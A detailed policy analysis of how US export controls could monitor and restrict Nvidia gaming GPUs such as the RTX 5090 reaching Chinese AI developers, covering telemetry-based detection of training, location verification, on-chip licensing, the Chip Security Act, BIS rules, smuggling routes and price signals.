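All of the results from NVML assume that the card's readings are accurate, and they seem to be on an undisguised workload. When Rahman and Tajdari compared an RTX 5080's readings with those from a smart plug at the wall, each extra watt in the card's reading matched an extra 0.97 watts at the plug.

But the owner of a computer controls the software that passes the readings on, and could invent them or replay readings recorded during permitted work. Rahman acknowledges this in *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding proposal for follow-up work. The project would put outside sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and a current probe, around six consumer RTX 3090 cards.

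Rahman and Tajdari say a monitor could rely on a card's own readings only if the hardware protected them from tampering, signed them, and checked that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Even the H100 has no tamper-proof record of how its owner uses it, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026).

A more basic problem for export control is that BIS would have no data to run even a perfect classifier on. A gaming card sends BIS nothing after it leaves the United States, and the license exceptions do not require its owner to share any readings.

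An outside probe avoids false readings but requires access to the building. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy with five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads on their H200. They expect that in real use an inspector would have to reach each machine and probably monitor it continuously on site, which BIS cannot do in China.

Kimpson's own method uses the same kind of probe but does not need examples of training. It learns from recordings of the owner's declared work and raises an alarm when the card does anything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, disguised or not, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method could suit a data center with a short list of permitted jobs, but not a gaming PC, where it would treat each newly installed game as undeclared work. It can also miss training if the recordings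 of declared work are wrong.

Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that works even if the owner controls both the computer and the GPU. The monitor sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which comes later if the GPU is busy with something else. In another version, the GPU must keep a large block of random data in its memory, and at random times the monitor sends puzzles that can be solved quickly only if the data is there. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead. A large language model pushed some of the block out of the GPU's memory and visibly delayed the answer.

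These tests ran alongside models doing inference on an H100 and a T4, an older data-center GPU. Monfared and colleagues give no error rates and tested no consumer cards. A late answer shows that a GPU is busy, but a demanding game would probably delay the answer too. The memory test would inconvenience gamers, since a block that took up the same share of an RTX 5090's memory would leave only 8 gigabytes for the game. If an owner in China ignores the puzzles, BIS learns nothing about the card.

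### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers are in a better position than BIS to detect training this way. A company that rents out GPUs usually controls the host computer, so its customers cannot easily falsify the readings. It also knows how many cards each customer rents and can see traffic between its servers. If the test flagged 2,000 cards that one customer had rented for a month, and those cards exchanged data in a regular rhythm, the provider would have good evidence that they were training a model together.

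This test could help monitor data centers outside China that rent gaming cards to Chinese companies. BIS's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for such data centers is based only on capacity, so telemetry would add information about use. A provider in Shanghai could run the same test on its own customers but would have little reason to tell BIS the result.

Providers and regulators would also want different thresholds. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to miss less training, and a provider to avoid flagging legitimate customers. They did not test servers that run inference for many users at once, which are common in commercial data centers. A provider would have to measure false alarms on such servers before acting on any result.

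### Gamers' privacy

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, text or model parameters. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect readings to be much the same whether a model answers questions about sports or cybersecurity. This is an advantage over software inspection for a company that wants to protect its trade secrets.

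In a home, the same readings show when someone plays games, for how long, and when nobody is using the computer. More detailed readings can identify programs. *NVBleed* (2025) used timing and activity counters on the links between Nvidia GPUs to tell 18 scientific and AI applications apart, scoring up to 98 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. It also identified 3D characters in the rendering program Blender, with a score of up to 92 percent. Recent gaming cards do not have these links, and it is unclear whether the nine NVML readings could identify individual games.

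Electricity data have already led to police checks on homes. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. Parshall also notes that US law protects homes from searches more strongly than it protects businesses.

There is little need to monitor homes for large training runs. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as about 20 American households, and rules out running it on a residential meter. Matching their 16-bit speed would take about 75 RTX 5090s, which would draw 43 kilowatts before cooling. A single RTX 5090 running at full power all day uses less than half as much electricity as an average household.

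Leaving homes out would also reduce false alarms. Suppose 50,000 of the million cards are in commercial buildings, including 5,000 of the 10,000 that are training. Testing only those 50,000 would produce about 4,900 correct alarms and 1,400 false ones, so 78 percent of the alarms would be correct instead of 25 percent. The monitor would miss the other 5,000 training cards, but those would be in people's homes, so few are likely to belong to a large cluster.

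## Checking where cards are and limiting how many can work together

A card's power and memory readings can suggest what it is doing, but not which country it is in. Some proposals would therefore require chips to prove their approximate location. Others would stop large numbers of chips from working together, so that a buyer who collected thousands could not easily train a large model on them. Nearly all of this work concerns data-center GPUs, and it is harder to apply to gaming cards for several reasons.

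### How location verification works

The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in each chip and keeps a matching public key. The chip uses the private key to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the secret. A location check then takes four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the card a random number and starts a clock.
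2. The card signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular card.
4. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light to get the greatest distance at which the card could be.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fiber. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limits are:

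vacuum: 10 ÷ 2 × 300 = 1,500 km

fiber: 10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km

Most internet traffic travels through fiber, so the card is probably within 1,000 km. But radio links are almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so only the 1,500 km limit is strict.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, Hainan island, is almost 2,000 km away, so a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, or even about 13, shows that the card is not there or on the Chinese mainland. A server in Hanoi, only about 150 km from the Chinese border, would need the reply within one millisecond to show the same. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the card must be within range of all of them.

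| Round trip | Greatest distance in a vacuum | Greatest distance in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |
| 100 ms | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |

A card's owner can delay its reply to a server but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the card is near the server. The longer the reply takes, the farther away the card could be, and if it takes about 134 milliseconds or more, the card could be anywhere on Earth.

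This is a problem for cards in homes, because a home internet connection can easily add 10 milliseconds, which loosens the limit by 1,500 km. The time the card takes to sign also loosens the limit. The server can subtract a known minimum signing time, but only if no card can sign faster.

The check also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. It works only when the card is switched on and connected. As with inspections, a missing reply from a home means much less than one from a data center. If 5 percent of the 1.04 million RTX 5090s in the central estimate for 2025 did not reply in a given month, that would be 52,000 cards, almost three times as many as a GPT-4-class training run needs.

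Even a perfect check would not show whether a card in Shanghai had arrived lawfully. For that, BIS would still need the exporter's records.

### What Nvidia offers

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centers. Its readings could indicate which country the chips are in, but Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

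On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software mandatory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and uses server telemetry and communication delays to check whether they are at authorized sites. A provider required to run the software cannot move its GPUs to another country undetected, but a smuggler who never installs it is unaffected.

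The service is for data centers and does not cover GeForce cards in PCs. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs support attestation, which produces signed proof of a chip's identity, but its GeForce cards do not. Nvidia could probably add attestation to a future top gaming card without designing a new chip for it. The RTX 5090 uses the same basic chip design as the RTX PRO 6000 server card, which has the security features that attestation relies on, according to Nvidia's specifications.

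### The Chip Security Act and BIS rules

Members of Congress have tried since 2025 to require such checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on every covered chip product within 180 days. The trade press reported at the time that covered products could include top gaming cards.

Later versions are looser. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered wording in June that would give the Commerce Department a year and let it choose among several methods:

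- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US company, or another reliable one, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by a trusted server, as in the steps above
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, like the registry CNAS proposed. The final rule could require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

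The amendment excludes products that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers. The RTX 5090 would therefore be exempt, while Nvidia's server cards with the same chip design would not. If the final law keeps this exclusion, it will not help locate gaming cards, even those in data centers.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill calls its audits "periodic", not random, so an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspector arrives. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound.

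In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had said in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine. In November it decided to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account more believable, at least for data-center GPUs.

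By December 9, 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. The House had included it, along with two other export-control bills, in its final version of the annual defense bill (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) and could vote on the defense bill that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

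The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved more slowly. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore location verification for advanced chips. BIS's November 2026 rule instead stresses due diligence, requiring data centers and exporters to check whether companies in arms-embargoed countries own or control their customers. Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule's main changes mentions no requirement to fit chips with location checks.

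### The fixed set

Location matters less if large numbers of cards cannot work together. In October 2023, BIS asked for public comments on technical ways to stop people from using large numbers of controlled chips together to train powerful AI models. BIS might then relax its controls on chips with a reliable limit of this kind.

A January 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms from RAND, a research organization, described two options. In the first, called a fixed set, each chip communicates at high speed only with the chips on its approved list, and slowly with any others. A company could buy a set of eight GPUs for fine-tuning or inference, but it could not join a thousand sets into an efficient training cluster.

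A gamer with one card would not need to connect it to any others. For someone building a cluster, the limit looks severe, since eight RTX 5090s at 30 percent utilization would need about 630 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. They also have only 256 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the values needed to fully train a model with 16 billion parameters, not counting activations.

But developers have become better at training over slow links. In the Covenant-72B run, about 20 participants with eight data-center GPUs each trained a model over such links, a setup very close to what a fixed set of eight would allow. The owner of 2,300 such sets would lose some efficiency and might need more cards, but the limit would not make training impossible. Preventing it would require an outside connection even slower than the ones those participants used.

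Connections between gaming cards are also harder to restrict. Nvidia could restrict the H100's NVLink connections without affecting anything else, but a gaming card receives a game's textures and shapes through the same slot that links it to other cards. When data arrives from the server's main memory, the card cannot easily distinguish game data from data sent by another card.

Nvidia's driver blocks direct traffic between cards, which is a crude version of a fixed set with one member, but Luo, Cui and colleagues could still combine adjustments at 14.8 GB per second. Slowing the whole slot would not solve this. In hardware reviewers' tests, running the RTX 5090's slot at a quarter of its full speed (about 16 GB per second in each direction) reduced performance by only a few percent in most games. A limit that gamers would barely notice would therefore leave about as much bandwidth as the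 Tsinghua team used without its modified driver.

Repairs are another difficulty, since someone would have to approve the replacement each time a card in a set failed. This would be routine for a large cluster, but a small studio with four cards might wait days for an answer.

The closest thing to a clustering limit in the current rules is legal rather than technical: BIS's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for serving companies based in arms-embargoed countries, which applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count as linked if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing its cards between two connected data centers, but to enforce this, BIS has to find out that the data centers are connected.

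### Offline licensing

RAND's second option is offline licensing, in which a chip needs renewed permission to keep running. The owner reads a random number from the chip and sends it to the issuer, which might be the manufacturer or a government. If the issuer approves, it returns a signed license for that chip and that number. The chip checks the signature and adds a certain amount of computing to its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. The system is "offline" because the chip does not need its own internet connection, since the license can arrive by any route.

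*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by James Petrie to spread small security blocks across the whole chip, each of which checks the license and uses fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Each block controls part of the chip's essential circuits, so disabling one would not remove the controls on the rest.

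A cheaper design would use the H100's existing counters for operations, memory access and data traffic, and add a maximum set by the license. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

The effect on gamers would depend on the allowance. If it permitted 500 hours at full power every 100 days, someone who plays for 20 hours a week would use at most 286 of those hours and would notice only the renewals. A card in a training cluster runs for all 2,400 hours, so the owner would need either 4.8 times as many cards to finish in 100 days, about 88,000 instead of 18,400, or 480 days with the original number. Film studios that render day and night would need a larger allowance, and some companies training models would ask for one too.

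Renewals would also help the issuer spot large holdings, since a request for thousands of licenses from one owner would stand out. But a gamer's card would depend on the issuer for as long as it was in use. If the issuer's service failed or the manufacturer stopped supporting an old model, a working card would become useless.

None of these controls is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If work began now, the controls would be widely deployed between about 2032 and 2034. The wording that Huizenga offered would not require them either. Under that wording, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, anything else that may hinder a chip's functions, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

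### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one kind of work on gaming cards. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. That February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its Ethereum mining speed without slowing games.

Nvidia said its driver looked for specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm but did not publish the details. The algorithm is fairly distinctive because it constantly reads small pieces of data from random places in a file of several gigabytes and does little arithmetic with them. Nvidia also said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another so that users could not simply remove the limiter.

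The limiter failed within a month, when Nvidia accidentally published a test driver in March that switched it off in some setups. That May, Nvidia began selling several models with a stronger version. By August, mining programs had recovered about 70 percent of full speed on these cards, and in May 2022 other programs restored all of it. The second version therefore worked fully for about three months and at least partly for about a year. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter no longer mattered.

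Even a partial restriction made the cards less profitable for miners during a shortage, which may have been enough for Nvidia. An export-control agency needs a stronger restriction, because a training cluster could run for years after someone defeated its limiter.

Training would also be harder to recognize than mining, because miners had to run the exact algorithm the Ethereum network required, while developers can change their training software however they like. A limiter would therefore need something like the telemetry classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari tested. If games set off their classifier as often as other harmless work did, a three-hour gaming session would have about 11 half-minute slowdowns.

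A general limit on AI arithmetic does not require detecting how a card is being used. Nvidia took this approach with the original RTX 5090 D for China, which has as many processing cores as the RTX 5090 and runs most games about as fast. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 29 percent lower because Nvidia slowed its AI calculations. If training slows by the same share, a cluster would need about 26,000 of these cards instead of 18,400, which would make training more expensive but not prevent it. The approach fits IAPS's advice that manufacturers look for technical ways to make gaming cards more distinct from data-center GPUs.

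### Driver license, warranty and support

The simplest restriction is a contract. Since late 2017, Nvidia's license for GeForce drivers has included a clause stating that the software is "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. When Nvidia introduced the clause, critics complained that it did not define a data center, so it was unclear whether a university's server room counted.

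The clause has kept large Western companies cautious, because they have lawyers and buy other products from Nvidia. Rental platforms still openly offer RTX 4090s and 5090s. A Chinese owner who obtained cards illegally has even less reason to worry about a lawsuit over software.

In 2024, IAPS recommended that manufacturers void the warranty on gaming cards they suspect were used in data centers in countries of concern. It also recommended that manufacturers state publicly that they would not provide customer support or software updates to the owners of those cards.

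The financial effect would be small. A cluster of 18,400 cards would lose about 460 each year, and replacing them would cost $3.2 million, compared with $129 million for the whole cluster. Constant use might double or triple the failures, but an owner who can pay for the cluster can also buy spares.

The policy could also reduce what the monitor learns, because owners who expect a refusal will stop making the warranty claims that might reveal a cluster. It might be more useful for manufacturers to accept the claims and record the serial numbers and addresses.

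Refusing driver updates would have a longer-lasting effect, because new training software often needs recent drivers. But Nvidia lets anyone download GeForce drivers without proving who they are, so it would have to check every gamer's identity to refuse a few companies. An owner could also keep using a working older driver.

### Should top gaming cards have built-in controls?

The argument for including consumer cards is strongest for location checks, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. If the checks become standard on data-center GPUs, smugglers will have a reason to switch to products without them, and an RTX 5090 would be the most powerful card that the Chip Security Act leaves out. Adding the checks to only the top one or two consumer models would leave most gamers unaffected, since few buy cards this expensive.

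The cost per card is probably modest if the chip already has the necessary circuits. Servers, customer support and investigations would cost more. A check that wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million cards each month would create 10,000 cases a month, ten times the number of inspection visits BIS made worldwide in all of 2021.

Security flaws are a more serious objection, especially to any control that can stop a card. Someone who stole the license issuer's key could switch off gaming PCs around the world, or license a cluster that the issuer had refused. A similar theft happened in February 2022, when hackers broke into Nvidia's network and stole certificates that the company had used to sign software. Criminals later used them to make malware look legitimate. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial chip designers are under pressure to release products quickly and often compromise on security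 testing, while buyers cannot easily judge how secure a chip is. A location check is less dangerous than a license because a flaw in it may give a false location but need not disable the card.

Chinese buyers may also refuse cards with built-in controls. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, citing US lawmakers' demands for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. A year later, Beijing objected to adding the Chip Security Act and the two other bills to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

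These suspicions are not unreasonable. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they think a sufficiently suspicious state may accept only a design it helped create. They suggest open designs, or two security processors from rival countries that must agree on every output. Paired processors could make sense for chips under an arms-control treaty, but no manufacturer is likely to put them in a gaming card.

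Chinese distrust limits what location checks can do in China. Beijing could forbid owners to answer foreign servers, or block those servers altogether. Cards there would then stop responding, including the many that had entered lawfully. The checks would still be useful in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where honest buyers can use them to show that their cards have not been sent on to China.

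New controls would not affect the cards already in circulation. The central estimate of 1.04 million RTX 5090s covers only 2025, and people also bought RTX 4090s for more than two years before that, so there are probably several million top gaming cards without built-in controls. A GPT-4-class run would need less than 2 percent of the RTX 5090s from 2025. These cards will also stay useful for some time, since the RTX 5090 is only 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090 by Nvidia's 8-bit figures. If Nvidia added controls in 2028, a cluster builder could still buy older cards for years, though at a higher price as they became scarce.

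Clustering limits and offline licenses therefore seem hard to justify for gaming cards. They would take years to develop, would put millions of ordinary owners at some risk, and would leave a large stock of uncontrolled cards available to anyone building a cluster. A signed identity is easier to justify because it cannot disable anything and would let an inspector confirm that a server contains the cards on the invoice, even if someone had removed their labels.

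BIS could limit the location checks to bulk buyers, for example by requiring them for exports of more than 500 top gaming cards to one company. A firm in Penang with 2,000 cards on business-grade fiber could respond to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds every month. Gamers would be exempt, but so would smugglers who buy cards one at a time from shops, and BIS would still need payment records and tips to find those smugglers.

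## Keeping the monitoring current as products, rules and routes change

A rule for exports of more than 500 top gaming cards works only if BIS keeps its list of those cards up to date. Since 2023, Nvidia has launched three slower cards for China, BIS has rewritten its rules several times, and smugglers have moved from one region to another. Even a careful estimate can therefore be badly wrong a year later.

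### Cards made for China

Nvidia designed each of the three cards to stay just below a US limit:

| Card | Launch | Difference from the standard card | Limit it stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | December 2023 | About 11% less computing power | TPP of 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | About 29% lower TPP | TPP of 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | The same cut in TPP, and 24 GB of memory instead of 32 | Memory bandwidth, reportedly 1,400 GB/s |

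The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule that prompted the RTX 4090 D in the Federal Register on October 25, 2023. Burke and Benson date the card's launch to December 28, nine weeks later. Nvidia cut the TPP by 11 percent, from 5,285 to about 4,700, but said that demanding games ran only about 5 percent slower. It also said that buyers could overclock the card, or run it faster than its factory setting. An increase of slightly over 2 percent would raise the TPP back above 4,800.

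The RTX 5090 D followed the same limit. Then, in April 2025, BIS sent companies letters that restricted memory bandwidth, and the 5090 D's 1,792 GB/s was above the reported limit. By June, according to Burke and Benson, the trade press was reporting a version with less memory, which Nvidia launched in August as the 5090 D V2. Each memory chip has its own connection to the GPU, so removing a quarter of the chips also removes a quarter of the bandwidth:

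1,792 × 24 ÷ 32 = 1,344 GB/s

The V2 calculates as fast as the first 5090 D but has less memory, so a model that needs 1,600 GB for full training would require 67 cards instead of 50.

Sellers and buyers often write "5090" for all three cards in this family. An analyst who treats 10,000 RTX 5090 Ds as standard cards overstates their training capacity by about 40 percent, and may also mistake lawful sales for smuggling. Chinese rules complicate this further. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) links to a report that China has refused import permits for the V2, which Nvidia made only for China.

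A monitor who counts only GeForce gaming cards may miss the next important product. Chinese companies have placed very large orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that US rules allow Nvidia to sell to China. Production plans are also an unreliable guide to demand for such products. According to a July 2025 DigiTimes report cited by Burke and Benson, Nvidia was aiming to ship two million units of a similar card, the RTX 6000D. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Chinese firms then showed little interest in it.

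### Dating the rules

An analyst needs the exact date a rule took effect to tell whether a shipment was lawful, and news reports are not reliable enough for this. *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe*, a December 2026 article by TechSpot, puts the start of licensed H200 sales to China in early 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice easing its policy appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026. Anyone who relied on the article would wrongly expect to find three years of lawful H200 imports before the notice.

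Official dates for the same rule can differ by a few days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the latest rule on November 15, but the rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it.

Requirements also move from one section of the rules to another. BIS requires a license for exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer's office is. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* traces this requirement to November 2023 and explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it to another section in January 2025. Someone who checked only the old section might conclude that BIS had dropped that part.

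Some changes have dates set long in advance. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. A monitor should have put that date in the calendar a year earlier, because many more buyers would need a license once the suspension ended.

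The November 2026 rule sets more such dates. Morrison Foerster reports that certain shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period, which ends around December 19. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterward. Data centers that already provide a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about February 17, to obtain a license.

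### From Southeast Asia to Europe

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that smugglers who used to buy restricted Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia were increasingly buying them in Europe. According to TechSpot's summary, people in the trade said the shift began in late 2025 and had sped up in recent months. They described the European routes as smaller and less reliable. These routes mostly carry individual chips, while those through Southeast Asia could handle whole training servers.

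Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, links the smugglers' move to Europe with the new license requirements for Southeast Asian data centers. Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners in November to stop shipping servers to four countries in the region (ChinaTechNews.com, *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO*, 2026). These steps may have sped up the move but cannot have started it, because sellers began using Europe about a year earlier.

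All of this comes from unnamed people who each see only part of the trade, so it shows the direction of change but not its size. Even so, it is enough to make some existing indicators unreliable. Epoch AI found a gap of $3.2 billion between China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025. If that gap shrinks in 2027, smuggling may have fallen, or it may have moved to other routes. Suppose smugglers used to send $100 million of goods a month through Southeast Asia and $5 million through Europe, and now send $40 million and $45 million. A monitor who watches only Southeast Asia would report a 60 percent fall, but the total has fallen by only 19 percent.

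Customs agencies record servers and loose cards under different codes, so a search for servers alone would miss much of the European trade. A route that carries single cards also suits gaming cards better than one built around servers, so gaming cards may make up a larger share of smuggled goods than before. The report gives no figures on this.

### Beijing's import limits

Chinese companies' demand for gaming cards depends partly on which other Nvidia chips Beijing lets them import. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has sometimes approved foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, in a ratio described as 70:30. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s and related chips to China under license. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports,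 according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

The figure of 600,000 is uncertain because Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25 does not account for a stock that large. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed products to China that quarter, or about 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. It may have sold others in earlier quarters, or may not have sold all of the stored chips yet.

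US approvals are an even poorer guide to deliveries. According to TechSpot, a House committee found that the US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, most of which never shipped.

If the stock of H200s in Hong Kong is as large as Reuters reported, it has the 16-bit training speed of about 2.8 million RTX 5090s. That is 47 times the central estimate of 60,000 cards that reached China in 2025. If Beijing admitted the H200s, gaming cards would quickly become much less important, and a monitor would have to redo any forecast of how many Chinese AI companies will buy.

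Reports on the RTX Pro 5500 show how quickly such forecasts can change. In September 2026, China's industry ministry asked large technology companies how many they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026), and signaled that it might allow the purchases. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gave a much lower figure for deliveries than Reuters had in October:

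| Month (2026) | Report | Orders from China | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Stan, relaying Reuters | More than 6 million | 5–10%, or at least 300,000–600,000 |
| November | Tom's Hardware | $70 billion, or about 6.1 million at $11,400 each | About 1%, or 61,000 |
| December | TechSpot, relaying the Financial Times | About 2 million | Unlikely to ship for now |

The 2 million figure comes from a single data-center executive, who may not have known about every order. The larger figures may also exaggerate demand, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. In this case, the obstacle was Nvidia rather than Beijing. Nvidia reportedly blamed limited production at first, and the executive later said Nvidia might ship the card after reassessing its business in China.

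The companies want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, so its absence would not directly push them to train on gaming cards. But they may use gaming cards for inference instead, and a monitor could then see bulk purchases that are not for large training runs.

### What the price of an RTX 5090 can show

Chip sellers told the Financial Times that the price of an RTX 5090 in China rose from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months, or from about $3,000 to $7,500. That might look like proof that enforcement is working, but at least three causes could produce the same rise:

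- Fewer cards may be reaching China.
- Chinese AI companies may want more of them.
- Memory may have become dearer, which would raise the cost of making the card for buyers everywhere.

Prices in other countries help tell these apart. In the United States, the card usually cost more than $7,000 in October 2026, so the Chinese price in December was at most about 7 percent higher. In Germany, it cost at least €5,000 in September, up from €2,329 at launch (Hintze, *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke*). A shortage in China alone would not explain these prices.

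The premium, meaning the extra amount that Chinese buyers pay, is therefore a better sign of scarcity in China than the price itself. Mujtaba's June figures make it possible to compare the RTX 5090 with two products that AI companies also buy:

| Product | Price in China | Price in the United States | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight B300s, June 2026 | $1.1 million | About $400,000 | 175% |
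| RTX Pro 6000, June 2026 | About $20,000 | Up to $13,250 | At least 51% |
| RTX 5090, late 2026 | About $7,500 | More than $7,000 | Up to 7% |

Export controls seem to make servers far scarcer in China than gaming cards. The price comparison is rough because the prices come from different months, and it shows only the size of the premium, not how it changed. If an RTX 5090 cost $3,000 in the United States in July, prices rose together in both countries. If it already cost $5,000 in the United States, the card used to be cheaper in China, and something changed in the Chinese market too.

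Higher memory prices probably explain only part of the rise. The Chinese price went up by $4,500, or about $140 for each of the card's 32 GB, while at its launch price of $1,999 the whole card cost only $62 per GB. The RTX Pro 6000 is a useful comparison because it uses the same basic chip design with 96 GB of memory. Its US price had risen by about $4,400, a little over 50 percent, to $13,250. Even if memory caused all of that increase, it would come to $46 per GB, or about $1,500 for an RTX 5090. However, memory prices may have risen further since June, and a memory shortage can also limit how many cards Nvidia's partners can build.

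That leaves supply and demand, which are harder to separate because both raise the price. They have opposite effects on the number of cards sold:

| Further data | If fewer cards reach China | If Chinese AI demand grows | If memory becomes dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in other countries | Little change | Some rise, if Chinese buyers buy there | Similar rise |
| Rent for an hour on an RTX 5090 in China | Rises | Rises | Rises later, as owners replace cards |
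| Price of older cards with less memory | Rises, as buyers switch | Rises | Rises less |
| Number of cards sold in China | Falls | Rises | Falls |

TechSpot reports that renting GPUs in China has become more expensive, which fits either of the first two causes. Mujtaba reports that, according to several traders, Chinese customers were buying a wider range of Nvidia hardware, including gaming cards that workshops can modify for AI. This is some evidence of growing demand, although traders benefit from saying their goods are popular. Strong AI demand in several countries, together with more expensive memory, fits these reports better than a shortage in China alone. Only the number of cards sold could confirm the cause, and no public source provides it.

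The price rise also affects other indicators. At $3,000 per card, $50 million of imports represents about 16,700 cards, but at $7,500 it represents about 6,700. The number of US export filings could have risen in 2026 even if exports had not, because a single card is now worth more than the $2,500 filing threshold.

### Fewer cards for the same ability

The standard cluster of 18,400 RTX 5090s could complete a GPT-4-class run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, through better training data, model designs and training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. After one year at that rate, the number of cards would be:

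18,400 ÷ 6 ≈ 3,070

These cards would draw about 1.8 megawatts instead of 10.6. At $7,500 each, they would cost $23 million instead of $138 million. In the central estimate for 2025, one owner would need 5 percent of the year's cards instead of 31 percent. An owner could put a cluster this size in an ordinary commercial building, where satellite images would be almost no help.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

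| Yearly gain | Cards after one year | Cards after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| Threefold | 6,130 | 2,040 |
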